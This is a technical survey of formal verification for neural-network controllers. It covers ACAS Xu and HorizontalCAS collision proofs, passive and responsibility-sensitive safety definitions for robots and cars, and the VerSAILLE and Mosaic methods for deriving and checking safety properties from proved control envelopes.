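In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) simulated a million encounters between a drone and a straight-flying intruder at the same altitude, with random positions, speeds and headings, and 8 ended in a collision. When the intruder held a constant turn, the number rose to between 411 and 599, depending on the turn. A faster intruder that keeps turning towards the drone can force a collision whatever the drone does, so any proof of safety has to assume limits on how the intruder moves.

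### A proof for fast drones

Most of the collisions involved a slow drone, so Bak and Tran repeated the search for drones that fly at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, using a finer grid with 3.7 million cells. After 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors, the program ruled out every cell, which proves that the rounded system is safe at these speeds. The proof does not cover the original networks, which can give a different advisory for inputs between grid points.

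Bak and Tran also checked for collisions only once per second, so they could have missed some. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 ft/s cross the whole 1,000 ft wide collision zone in 0.42 seconds, which can fall between two checks. The collisions they found are still valid, because finding the aircraft in the zone at a single moment is enough to establish a collision.

Even the rounded system is not safe for slightly slower drones. For drone speeds of 950 to 1,000 ft/s, Bak and Tran found a collision in the original networks with the drone at 964.1 ft/s and the intruder at 1,198 ft/s. The aircraft start at different altitudes, 75 seconds before they lose vertical separation.

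This is the least certain of their collisions. The aircraft end up 498.5 ft apart, only 1.5 ft inside the limit. Bak and Tran also list 50 seconds as one of the nine values of τ, while Katz and colleagues list 40, as do Sheikhi and Bak. The run switches networks at the times that fit 50. If 40 is correct, ten of the 76 decisions in the run came from the wrong network, which could matter with so small a margin. The same doubt applies to the part of the proof that covers converging altitudes, but not to the three runs at equal altitudes, where τ is always 0.

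In 2023 Sheikhi and Bak judged that tools for analysing unmodified networks could not yet verify the prototype under its full operating conditions. The collisions already refute the claim that the prototype is always safe under those conditions, since one collision in a real run is enough. A safety proof for the unmodified networks is possible only under narrower conditions, such as a minimum drone speed.

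### Looking ahead for a fixed time

Many closed-loop tools work forwards, enclosing the reachable states step by step for a fixed number of steps. If no enclosure includes a collision state, the vehicle is safe for that period, but the result does not cover anything later. The cruise-control benchmark described earlier covers only five seconds. The three ACAS Xu runs at equal altitudes take about one to two and a half minutes to reach a collision, so an analysis that stopped after 20 seconds would report all three as safe.

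Adding steps makes the analysis less precise, because each enclosure is an overestimate and the next one starts from it. Suppose the intruder can be anywhere in a square 80 ft wide. In coordinates that turn with the drone, a strong turn rotates the square by 3° every second. After one second the square is the same size, but the smallest upright box around it is 5% wider. If the tool continues from that box, the box grows by another 5% each second. It is 216 ft wide after 20 seconds and about 1,580 ft wide after a minute, although the intruder is still somewhere in an 80 ft square. The analysis may then report a possible collision that no real encounter can produce.

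Wider boxes also produce more branches. A box may contain some states in which the network would turn left and others in which it would turn right, and the tool has to follow both. With five advisories, each box can split into five every second, so one box can become about 95 trillion after 20 seconds.

In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), Clavière, Asselin and colleagues limited the number of boxes to five by merging the closest ones with the same advisory, which makes them wider again. They analysed the prototype's five equal-altitude networks over 20 seconds, with the drone at 700 ft/s, the intruder at 600 ft/s and a sensor range of only 8,000 ft. They counted a starting state as proved only if the intruder had left sensor range by the end, so they would not miss a collision later in the same encounter. They also analysed every moment between decisions.

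The computation took about 12 days and proved 90.3% of the starting states safe. The share was about 75% for intruders approaching from the front left or front right, and 85% to 100% for those from other directions. The result for the remaining 9.7% is inconclusive. These states may lead to collisions, or the boxes may have been too wide to prove them safe.

Other shapes reduce the overestimates. Star sets, for example, can represent a rotated square exactly. *Neural network verification methods for closed-loop ACAS Xu properties* (Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) used them to analyse selected encounters. Bak and Tran note that such proofs had covered only small sets of starting states.

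### A proof with no time limit

A forward analysis can cover all future time if its set of reachable states stops changing. Julian and Kochenderfer achieved this for HorizontalCAS, a smaller system they modelled on early versions of ACAS Xu. It has 40 networks with 125 neurons each. The drone flies at a constant 200 ft/s and turns at exactly the advised rate, while the intruder flies straight at a constant 185 ft/s.

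They divided the possible situations into 74.1 million cells. For each cell, they used the interval-based verifier of Wang and colleagues to find every advisory the networks might give anywhere inside it, which took 14.8 billion queries and 227 processor-hours. They then calculated which cells an encounter could reach one second later, and repeated this step.

When the aircraft lost vertical separation, none of the reachable cells contained a collision. But the aircraft might stay at the same altitude, so Julian and Kochenderfer continued the calculation. After another 115 seconds, the set of reachable cells was the same as one second before. Every later step must then give the same set, so no collision can follow.

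Clavière and colleagues object that this method, like the backward search, checks the aircraft only at whole seconds. That is harmless here because the proof guarantees a separation of at least 1,046 ft at each whole second, and the aircraft can approach each other by at most 193 ft in half a second, so they never come closer than about 850 ft.

The proof depends heavily on its assumptions. A slight widening of the permitted turn rates was enough to bring a collision within reach. Julian and Kochenderfer then retrained the networks to alert more readily, and the new networks remained safe with deviations of up to 0.2° per second, at the price of more frequent alerts. They could not prove safety for aircraft of equal speed, or with position errors of up to 5% of the distance. With these errors, many cells allowed both strong left and strong right, so the analysis had to include encounters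 in which the drone keeps reversing its turn until it collides. Because the cells overestimate, these failures are inconclusive and do not prove that a real collision exists. (A companion system that advises climbs and descents passed a similar analysis.)

Bak and Tran applied their backward search to the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same two fixed speeds and proved the rounded system safe in 61 seconds. This suggests that rounding saves far more computation than shrinking the networks does.

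In 2026, Christensen and colleagues compared the HorizontalCAS network with the original table at every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever the network was wrong. In their best designs, the network alone is right at 97% or more of the points, and with the stored corrections the system matches the table at all of them. This removes errors like the violation of property 8, but it does not prove that the drone avoids collisions. The table's designers balanced the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts, so some encounters may end in a collision even with a perfect copy of the table.

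## Definitions of safe motion around obstacles

A general property has to follow from a definition of safe motion. Defining safe motion as never colliding with anything requires more than any controller can guarantee on its own, since a forklift can drive into a robot that is parked in a corner. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes the same problem in traffic, where a car closely surrounded by other cars can do nothing to stop one of them from hitting it.

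The problem is general, as Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012) explain in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*. If a robot knows only where an obstacle is and how fast it can go, the obstacle could later be anywhere in a disc that grows with time. Eventually the disc covers the whole area in which the robot moves, so no place is certain to be free. Earlier researchers could rule out collisions only under strong assumptions, such as the robot being faster than every obstacle by a certain factor. A usable definition therefore has to state what obstacles can do and which collisions count as the robot's failures.

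### Inevitable collision states

An inevitable collision state is one from which a collision eventually follows, whatever the vehicle does. Fraichard and Asama (2004) named these states in *Inevitable collision states*. LaValle, in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle two metres from a wall and travelling at 100 km/h. The ACAS Xu property that requires a turn less than 0.7 seconds before a near mid-air collision applies in such states.

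To stay out of these states, a robot must meet three requirements listed in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007). It must account for its own dynamics, account for how obstacles will move, and look ahead without a time limit. For example, a robot that moves at 1 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s² needs 0.5 m to stop in front of a wall. If an obstacle keeps coming towards it at 1 m/s, the robot needs 2 m, because it has to stop and then reverse until it matches the obstacle's speed.

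Fraichard found that the methods used on working robots all failed at least one requirement. The museum-guide robots Rhino and Minerva, for instance, chose speeds at which they could stop before reaching the nearest obstacle, but they treated every visitor as stationary. Both robots still worked in crowds without noticeable collision problems, but Fraichard conjectured that this was only because the visitors got out of the way.

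Meeting all three requirements is rarely possible. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* achieves safety for all future time in only two special cases. In *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios*, Maček, Vasquez and colleagues (2009) therefore proposed two weaker guarantees for a self-driving car. Passive safety requires the vehicle to be at rest whenever a collision happens. Passive friendly safety also requires that the other party had enough time to stop.

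Bouraine and colleagues then built a navigation method that is provably passively safe. The robot starts at rest, which always counts as passively safe, even if something is touching it. At each step, it accepts only commands that lead to a state with at least one collision-free braking manoeuvre. If it finds no better command at the next step, it carries out that manoeuvre. *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) applies passive safety to robots among pedestrians who may not move as predicted.

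### Four definitions

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) expresses these ideas as logical formulas and adds a definition for robots that cannot see all around them. It also proves that certain controllers satisfy each definition, using KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine step-by-step decisions with continuous motion. In the table, d is the distance between robot and obstacle, and v is the robot's speed.

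| Definition | What must hold | Assumption about obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Static | d > 0 | They never move |
| Passive | If v ≠ 0, then d > 0 | Their speed is at most V |
| Passive friendly | Passive safety, and d > V²/2bₒ + τV when the robot comes to a stop | As for passive, and they can brake at bₒ or harder after a reaction time of at most τ |
| Passive orientation | If v ≠ 0, then d > 0 or the obstacle came from outside the robot's view | Their speed is at most V |

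Static and passive safety differ when, for example, a person walks towards the robot. A robot that satisfies only the static definition brakes as if the person were standing still, so it may still be moving when they collide. Passive safety requires the robot to have stopped before any such collision.

Maček and colleagues use a railway track to distinguish passive safety from passive friendly safety. A passively safe robot may drive onto the track in front of a train, provided it can stop before the train hits it. But a train that travels at 30 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s² needs 450 m to stop. Under passive friendly safety, the robot may stop on the track only if the train is at least 450 m away, plus the distance it covers while the driver reacts.

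Passive orientation safety is weaker than passive safety. A passively safe robot has to brake when an obstacle is close behind it, even if it could drive away. Under passive orientation safety, the robot can drive on, because an obstacle that comes from outside its view is responsible for avoiding the robot. However, the robot must stay within the area that it could see when it chose its path. Mitsch and colleagues write this exception as "Visible ≤ 0 and |β| < γ", where Visible ≤ 0 means that the obstacle was out of view, β is the angle the robot has turned since choosing its path, and γ is the width of its view.

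This division of responsibility suits roads with lanes better than open floors. Two robots that drive side by side and see only a narrow strip ahead can collide when their paths cross, without either violating the definition. Bouraine and colleagues are more cautious about what a robot cannot see, treating every point on the edge of its view as an obstacle that may come towards it at top speed.

If every moving object is passively safe, no collisions happen, because at least one object in a collision has to be moving, and that object would have violated passive safety.

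### The distance needed before accelerating

A controller also needs a rule for individual commands. In the basic model of Mitsch and colleagues, the robot decides what to do at least every ε seconds. It may always brake at rate b along its current path, and a stationary robot may stay where it is. It may choose a new path and accelerate at rate A only if every obstacle is far enough away.

For stationary obstacles, the worst case is that the robot accelerates straight at one for the full ε seconds and only then brakes:

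1. While accelerating, it covers εv + Aε²/2 and reaches the speed v + Aε.
2. While braking, it covers (v + Aε)²/2b.

The sum of the two gives the static rule:

d > v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The term v²/2b is the braking distance from the current speed. The last bracket is the distance the robot covers before its next decision. This distance is multiplied by a factor greater than 1 because the robot gains speed in that time, which lengthens its braking distance by A/b times the distance in the bracket.

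If the obstacle can move, it may approach at speed V during the whole manoeuvre, which lasts ε + (v + Aε)/b seconds. Adding the distance it covers gives the passive rule:

d > v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

Here Vv/b is the distance the obstacle covers while the robot brakes from its current speed. The extra V in the last bracket accounts for the obstacle's movement before the next decision and during the additional braking time.

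Take a robot with v = 1 m/s, b = 1 m/s², A = 0.5 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, and obstacles with V = 1 m/s:

| Part of the distance | Static | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Robot brakes from its current speed | 0.500 m | 0.500 m |
| Robot accelerates, then brakes off the added speed | 0.154 m | 0.154 m |
| Obstacle approaches while the robot brakes from its current speed | – | 1.000 m |
| Obstacle approaches during the remaining time | – | 0.150 m |
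| Total | 0.654 m | 1.804 m |

At 1 m from an obstacle, the static rule permits this robot to accelerate, but the passive rule forbids it. A robot that had followed the passive rule from the start would never be 1 m from an obstacle at this speed, because it needs 1.5 m to stop even if it brakes immediately. At 1 m, the passive rule permits acceleration only from speeds below 0.59 m/s.

Passive friendly safety adds the obstacle's own stopping distance, V²/2bₒ + τV. If the obstacle brakes at 1 m/s² after half a second, this distance is 1 m and the total is 2.804 m.

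Passive orientation safety applies the passive rule only to visible obstacles, but it also requires that the robot be able to stop before its path leaves its view. A circular path of radius r leaves the view after γr metres (with γ in radians), and this length must exceed the static distance. With a 60° view, the robot in the example could not follow a curve with a radius below about 62 cm. The condition limits only the angle, so it always holds on a straight path. Engineers have to account for the sensor's range separately.

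### Why the rule works for every future moment

The proof of the passive rule uses an invariant, a condition that stays true under every permitted command. While the robot is moving, the invariant is d > v²/2b + Vv/b, which means it can still stop in time. When the robot brakes, the first term on the right shrinks at rate v and the second at rate V. The distance d shrinks at a rate of at most v + V, so braking preserves the invariant until the robot stands still. Accelerating preserves it too, because the rule requires enough distance for a full ε seconds of acceleration followed by braking.

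The robot starts at rest, where the invariant holds trivially. Every later state then satisfies it, however long the robot drives. This argument involves checking only one step, whereas the forward analyses of ACAS Xu had to enclose the reachable states second by second.

The result is far more general than a scenario property. The speeds, accelerations and times are symbols, so one proof covers all their values. The obstacle can be anywhere, and in one extension of the model it can change direction at any moment. The model does not specify how the robot chooses among the permitted commands, which together form a control envelope. The proof therefore applies to any controller that stays within the envelope, including a neural network. Engineers can turn the distance rule into a general property for a verifier to check.

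Mitsch and colleagues also proved versions for imperfect sensors and brakes. If the robot's position can be off by 10 cm, the passive distance in the example grows by 10 cm, to 1.904 m. If the brakes might deliver only half their nominal force, it grows to 3.405 m. The basic rule assumes full acceleration, but a refined one uses the acceleration the robot chooses. Under the refined rule, the robot in the example can hold its speed at a distance of 1.75 m but can't accelerate fully.

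Some of the required distance comes from simplifications in the basic proofs. They measure distance separately along two perpendicular axes and use the larger value, so an obstacle on the diagonal must be 2.55 m away instead of 1.80 m. They also treat the robot as a point, so engineers have to add its size to each obstacle.

Overestimating how fast obstacles can move can make a robot uselessly slow. In a doorway whose frame is 25 cm away, the example robot can accelerate up to about 0.57 m/s under the static rule. If the robot treats the frame as able to move at 1 m/s, the limit falls to 0.08 m/s. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved another version in which each obstacle has its own top speed, which is zero for a door frame. The guarantee no longer holds if a real obstacle exceeds its assumed speed, so the robot has to check these assumptions as it drives.

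### Responsibility-sensitive safety

Passive safety is too strict for road traffic. Suppose a car travels at 30 m/s, brakes at 8 m/s², accelerates at 2 m/s² and makes a control decision every 0.1 s. If other cars can also travel at 30 m/s, the passive rule requires a gap of 176 m to the car in front, because the rule covers the case where that car suddenly comes towards it at full speed. An oncoming car in the next lane would force the first car to stop.

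Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, assumes more reasonable behaviour from other drivers. It turns the legal duty of care into mathematical rules. A car must never cause an accident and must be careful enough to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. If every car followed these rules, there would be no accidents. The rules should also allow agile driving, because an overly defensive car confuses other drivers and blocks traffic.

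Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that several common ways of showing that a self-driving car is safe are inadequate. A company would need to test-drive a car for about 30 billion miles to show that it causes less than one fatality per billion hours, and would have to start again after every software change. Passing a list of scenarios is weak evidence because engineers may tune the car to the list.

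*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the original RSS paper does not state its rules in formal logic, so nobody can derive their consequences rigorously. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises RSS in KeYmaera X, the successor of KeYmaera, and proves that cars do not collide in the direction of travel. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) adds reaction delays and finds that the moment from which fault is judged can then differ between the two cars. It still proves that a car that follows the rules is never responsible.

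Experts disagree about whether safety should depend on blame. Amnon Shashua of Mobileye told Xconomy that accidents are inevitable while self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, and that manufacturers need a formal definition of blame because they will be liable (*Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech*, 2018). The safety engineer Philip Koopman argues in *The AV Blame Game* (2022) that assigning blame does not make roads safer and mostly helps companies avoid fixing problems. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman describes two robotaxis that hit the same towed vehicle on a single trip. The company blamed the way the truck was towing the vehicle, but later issued a recall to fix the fault.

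RSS, as described in Mobileye's *Paving the way toward safer roads for all*, requires a car to avoid accidents whenever possible, even those that others cause. Agreeing on the rules beforehand would also make it harder for a company to choose whom to blame after a crash. But a proof that a car will never be at fault does not show how often it will crash when other drivers break the rules. Passive safety makes less allowance for others' mistakes. Under that definition, a robotaxi that is moving when it hits a towed vehicle has committed a violation, even if the truck was towing the vehicle badly.

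### A robot that never moves

A robot that never moves satisfies all four definitions if it is parked clear of obstacles and leaves others room to stop. Mitsch and colleagues raise this objection and reply that safety and progress are separate requirements that need separate proofs, so they also prove four results about progress.

The simplest result concerns a robot on a straight path without obstacles that must stop inside a goal region. The robot must slow to an approach speed g before it arrives, and the region must be longer than εg + g²/2b. Under these conditions, the robot never overshoots, and at least one sequence of permitted commands takes it to the goal. With the braking rate and decision time used above, an approach at 0.5 m/s needs a region longer than 17.5 cm. In the second result, the robot must cross an intersection that an obstacle may also cross. The obstacle must keep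 moving at some minimum speed, since otherwise it could block the intersection forever.

Both results show only that the robot can succeed if it chooses well. They still permit a controller that always brakes and so never arrives. The other two results add deadlines and restrict the robot's choices. On the way to a goal region, for example, the robot must accelerate fully whenever it can do so without arriving too fast. Every permitted run then reaches the goal in time. With the values above, a robot that starts from rest 5 m before the region will have stopped inside it by the deadline if the deadline is more than 11.6 seconds away.

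All four results concern straight paths with at most one obstacle. In open space, an obstacle could move into each new path the robot chooses, so a progress requirement there also has to limit how long obstacles may block the robot.

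## Turning safe motion into a general input-output property

A proved distance rule keeps a robot safe whichever permitted command its controller chooses, but it does not show that a particular neural network always chooses a permitted one. VerSAILLE, a method introduced in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024), closes this gap by deriving a general property from a proved control envelope. If a network satisfies that property, its vehicle stays safe for unlimited time.

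### From an envelope to a property

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* illustrates the method with a very simple car. The car has a position p on a straight line and must keep p above 0. Its controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Prove an envelope safe. The envelope permits every velocity for which p + Tv > 0, so the car is still at a positive position after a full T seconds. With the theorem prover KeYmaera X, an engineer proves that a car that starts at a positive position and always takes a permitted velocity stays at positive positions forever. The invariant in this proof is p > 0.
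2. Extract the condition that marks permitted commands. A technique called ModelPlex computes this condition from the envelope, as a formula that relates the state before a decision to the chosen command. For this car it is essentially p + Tv > 0.
3. Check the network. For every input p > 0, its output v must satisfy p + Tv > 0.

The result is a general property whose precondition is the invariant and whose required output is the set of permitted commands. Unlike in the scenario properties, the required output changes with the input. If T is 0.5 s, the network may output any velocity above −4 m/s when the car is at 2 m, but only velocities above −2 m/s when it is at 1 m. Writing I for the invariant, C for the condition from step 2 and N for the network, the verifier has to settle this question:

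Is there an x such that I(x) is true and C(x, N(x)) is false?

The first two steps concern only the vehicle, so engineers who retrain the network need to repeat only the third. They can also take a proved envelope from the research literature instead of developing their own.

### Why checks of single decisions are enough

The soundness theorem of Teuber and colleagues requires a proof that a vehicle starting in a given set of states avoids all unsafe states if it always stays within the envelope. I is the invariant of that proof, and C is the ModelPlex condition. If a sound verifier reports that no x satisfies I(x) and violates C(x, N(x)), the vehicle steered by N also avoids all unsafe states from the same starting states, however many decisions N makes.

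The proof is by induction on the number of decisions:

1. The vehicle starts in a state that satisfies I, because the invariant has to hold in every starting state.
2. Whenever the network makes a decision in a state that satisfies I, its command satisfies C, because the verifier found no exception.
3. The envelope permits that command in that state, so the envelope's safety proof covers what happens next. The vehicle avoids the unsafe states until the next decision, and at that point it satisfies I again.
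4. Steps 2 and 3 therefore apply to the next decision, and to every decision after it.

The verifier therefore checks only one decision at a time, whereas the closed-loop method of Akinwande and colleagues follows the vehicle for a preset number of time steps. The theorem also covers the moments between decisions, because the KeYmaera X model allows the motion to stop at any moment up to T, and the vehicle must be safe wherever it stops.

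Checking each decision separately is enough here because a command satisfies C only if the vehicle can still avoid a collision afterwards. In the ACAS Xu run where the drone kept turning right until a faster intruder caught up with it, an envelope would have forbidden the turn, at the latest just before it made a collision unavoidable.

### A car that follows another car

The main example of Teuber and colleagues is a car behind another car that drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap and w the closing speed, which is positive when the gap is shrinking. The rear car makes a decision at least every T seconds and can brake at up to B. The invariant is

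p > 0 and p ≥ w²/2B

so the gap is always long enough for an emergency stop relative to the car in front. The envelope always permits full braking. It permits braking at a lower rate a, or accelerating (a negative a), under two conditions:

- At the end of the interval, the gap must still exceed the stopping distance: p − Tw + aT²/2 > (w − aT)²/2B.
- If the closing speed falls to zero before the interval ends, the gap must still be positive at that moment: p > w²/2a.

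(Teuber and colleagues switch the sign of the acceleration between the model in their main text and the conditions in their appendix. The formulas above count braking as positive.)

Their experiments use T = 0.1 and B = 100. At a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25, the stopping distance is 3.125, so the state satisfies the invariant. If the car neither brakes nor accelerates, the gap shrinks to 2.5 by the next decision, which is less than the stopping distance. The network therefore has to brake at at least about 22. At a gap of 50 and the same closing speed, it may accelerate fully.

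Teuber and colleagues trained a network with four layers of 64 ReLUs for this task. Using their verification tool, N³V, they found that about 3% of the network's inputs led to forbidden commands. One such input, a gap of about 5 with a closing speed of about 25, was close to the state in the example above, and a simulated run through it ended in a crash. They then retrained the network twice, starting about 13% of the training runs inside the regions where N³V had found violations. The final network satisfies the property everywhere except at gaps of up to 0.08 combined with low relative speeds, where an emergency brake can take over. The check took 124 seconds, and its result holds for trips of any length, provided the gap and the relative speed stay within the ranges N³V checked.

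They also gave the problem to four tools for closed-loop analysis, limited to 0.009% of the states that N³V had covered. Three reached no verdict. The fourth, NNV, took 711 seconds to prove the car safe for 0.1 seconds, the time between two decisions.

### A robot that turns or steps forward

The car has to look ahead because it cannot stop instantly. A slow robot that stands still between commands needs a much simpler envelope. The following example is invented for illustration.

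Take a round robot with the Turtlebot's dimensions: a radius r of 13.5 cm and a forward step s of 5 cm. It can turn on the spot or take one step forward, and all obstacles are fixed. The strip is the floor area that the robot's body covers during a step, from its present position to the next. The general property is:

Whatever the other readings and the goal, never step forward unless the strip is clear.

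Suppose that the robot starts clear of all obstacles, that its network satisfies this property and that its readings reveal everything in the strip. Then the robot never hits anything. The invariant is that no obstacle overlaps the robot's body, and the proof is again by induction:

1. The invariant holds at the start.
2. If the network chooses a turn, the round body stays on the same patch of floor, so it cannot touch anything new.
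3. If the network chooses a step, the property guarantees that the readings showed a clear strip. The readings reveal everything in the strip, so it really was clear, and it remains clear because the obstacles are fixed. The body stays inside the strip during the whole step, so the invariant holds throughout and at the end.

The robot is always permitted to turn, so it can never reach a position where every command leads to a collision. In a dead end, it can turn around and drive out.

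To check the property, an engineer has to translate "the strip is clear" into readings. Along a beam at an angle θ from straight ahead, the strip extends from the robot's centre to a distance of

s·cos θ + √(r² − s²·sin² θ)

for angles up to about 70°. This is the distance at which an obstacle would just touch the front of the robot after the step. For the Turtlebot's beams, it comes to 18.5 cm straight ahead, 17.6 cm at 30° and 15.3 cm at 60°. The beams at 90° add nothing, because the robot does not move sideways. (Seven beams cannot reveal everything in the strip, since a thin post fits between them.)

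The table compares this property with the forward-collision property of Amir and colleagues:

| Clause | Scenario property | General property |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Central beam reads 18.5 cm or less | Any beam shows an obstacle in the strip |
| Other beams | All six read at least 20 cm | Any values |
| Target | At least 0.2 away, at any angle | Any distance and angle |
| Required output | Forward does not score higher than both turns | At least one turn scores higher than forward |

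The clause about the other beams makes the largest difference. Amir and colleagues included it to ensure that the robot has a free direction to move in. But the robot can turn on the spot without free space beside it, so the general property can drop the clause. It then covers a robot that squarely faces a wall 17 cm away, a case that none of the three scenario properties covers.

The last clause settles ties. The scenario property allows the forward score to equal the higher turn score, in which case the robot may step forward, depending on how its software breaks the tie.

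The general property is more lenient in one respect, because it permits the harmless step past a small obstacle on the left that the left-collision property forbids.

Every input that violates the forward-collision property also violates the general one. Amir and colleagues found such inputs in 699 of their 780 networks, so at least those 699 would fail the general property. A network that always turns would satisfy the general property but never reach its target.

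### Curved conditions and many cases

A verifier can check the strip property with five queries. In each query, one of the five forward-facing beams is short and the other eight inputs range freely, so every precondition is a box.

Most envelopes are harder to check. A car's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, so the car's invariant has a curved boundary, but standard verifiers accept only linear conditions. Envelopes also combine many conditions with "and" and "or". Standard verifiers need these combinations as a list of separate cases, which grows very quickly. For example, "(a or b) and (c or d)" expands into four cases, and 40 such pairs joined by "and" expand into about a trillion.

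Replacing the curves with straight edges can make the answer worthless. Teuber and colleagues tried to use NNV to prove that no run of the car leaves the invariant. NNV accepts only sets with straight edges, so they had to shrink the set of starting states. With one choice of settings, NNV "verified" the original network for gaps between 2 and 3, although they already had concrete counterexamples for that network. Shrinking the set had removed the states near the edge of the invariant, where a network is most likely to make a fatal mistake.

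Their own algorithm, Mosaic, uses straight edges to narrow the search but keeps the exact curves for the final test:

1. It brackets each curved condition between linear ones. With B = 100 and closing speeds from 50 to 100, the stopping distance lies between 12.5 and 50. A gap of 50 or more is certainly long enough and a gap below 12.5 is certainly too short, so the exact curve matters only in between.
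2. It divides the input space into tiles that do not overlap. Within a tile, each linear condition on the inputs is either true everywhere or false everywhere. Mosaic combines all the forbidden outputs for a tile into a single query, so the verifier does not analyse the same inputs again for every forbidden output.
3. It runs a standard verifier on each tile. The verifier returns every linear piece of the network that may contain a violation.
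4. It tests each of these pieces against the exact curves. On a single piece the network is one linear formula, so an exact solver has only the inputs as unknowns, however many neurons the network has. If the solver finds no violation, the piece was a false alarm.

In one aircraft case, the property combines 110 distinct conditions. Rewriting it naively could produce up to 39 trillion cases, whereas Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries.

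Teuber and colleagues proved that Mosaic is sound and complete for networks built from linear pieces, such as ReLU networks. Completeness depends on the final test, which removed 1,889 false alarms for the large car-following network with the standard setting. Teuber and colleagues also gave six general-purpose solvers the car-following problem with the whole network encoded as one formula, and none reached a verdict. The main drawback of Mosaic's exact test is that its worst-case running time rises extremely fast with the number of inputs, so the method suits controllers with few inputs.

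In some problems, a well-chosen property avoids the curve. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that sets doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. After a dose, the concentration in the blood rises and falls along an exponential curve, but the peak is proportional to the dose. The property requires the current concentration plus the new dose's peak to stay within the safe limit. This condition is linear, so the verifier Marabou can check it. A separate proof shows that meeting this condition keeps the concentration within the limit for any number of doses, as long as each dose has time to peak before the next.

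Straight edges can also be accurate enough if there are many of them. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues studied a spacecraft whose speed limit falls as it approaches another to dock. The limit depends on the lengths of two vectors, and these lengths are curved functions of the vectors' components. They replaced each length with linear functions in 400 directions, which changes it by at most about 0.003%.

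### Aircraft that climb and descend

The hardest test of VerSAILLE so far involves networks for vertical collision avoidance, which advise a pilot to climb or descend. Each network has six layers of 45 ReLUs and chooses among nine advisories. The previous advisory determines which network is used. Earlier researchers had proved these networks safe in some special cases and found failures in others.

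Teuber and colleagues used an envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had proved safe. They assumed that the intruder flies level and checked altitude differences of up to 8,000 ft, vertical speeds of up to 100 ft/s for the pilot's own aircraft, and times of 6 to 40 seconds until the aircraft come close horizontally.

| Previous advisory | Verdict | Counterexample regions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
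| Do not climb | Holds | – | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | Holds | – | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Violated | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Violated | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Violated | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Violated | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Violated | 5,259 | 3.66 |
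| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Violated | 7,846 | 4.45 |

The region counts show how many linear pieces of each network contain a violation, but not how large those pieces are. N³V found the first violation in each of the six unsafe cases in about 2 to 85 minutes and spent the remaining time listing the others.

For each unsafe case, Teuber and colleagues also give a concrete run that ends in a near mid-air collision. In one, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more. The network then advises a descent, and the near collision follows six seconds later. A different advisory would have avoided it.

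The two proofs don't cover "clear of conflict" advisories, which Teuber and colleagues left out, as Jeannin and colleagues had. A network could therefore give the all-clear too early without violating the property. The proofs also assume that the intruder flies level. When Teuber and colleagues allowed it to climb or descend, an incomplete search found near collisions even after "do not climb" and "do not descend" advisories. In one of these runs, the network first advises "do not climb" and then advises climbing at 1,500 ft/min or more.

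These networks, with 270 ReLUs, were the largest that Teuber and colleagues had verified. They knew of no earlier method with unlimited-time guarantees that had handled more than 30 neurons in a similar setting.

In 2025, *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* applied the method to highway driving behind a car whose speed can change. The first network had 14,917 counterexample regions. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in normal traffic, all of which braking would have prevented. The second network had only two layers of 16 neurons, because the computation needed to list all violations grows exponentially with network size. Its training included many more emergency stops by the cars ahead. It then completed 1,000 test runs against a braking car without a crash, but N³V still found 11,059 counterexample regions.

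### Safe networks that fail the check

An envelope is a sufficient but not necessary condition for safety, so a network can violate the property without ever causing a collision. This can happen when the network gives forbidden commands only in states the vehicle never reaches. For example, a cautious car might always keep a gap of more than 50. If its network would output a fatal command at a gap of 5, the check would fail even though the car never gets that close.

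It can also happen because the envelope forbids harmless commands. In *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues proved which states and commands are safe for an off-road vehicle driving between waypoints. Their first version was too conservative for practical use, so they relaxed the conditions and redid the proof.

The natural remedy is to widen the envelope. *CESAR* (2023), which studies how to generate envelopes automatically, shows that a larger invariant always gives an envelope at least as permissive, and defines what makes an envelope optimal. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) instead computes an envelope numerically and then proves it correct in the logic that KeYmaera X uses.

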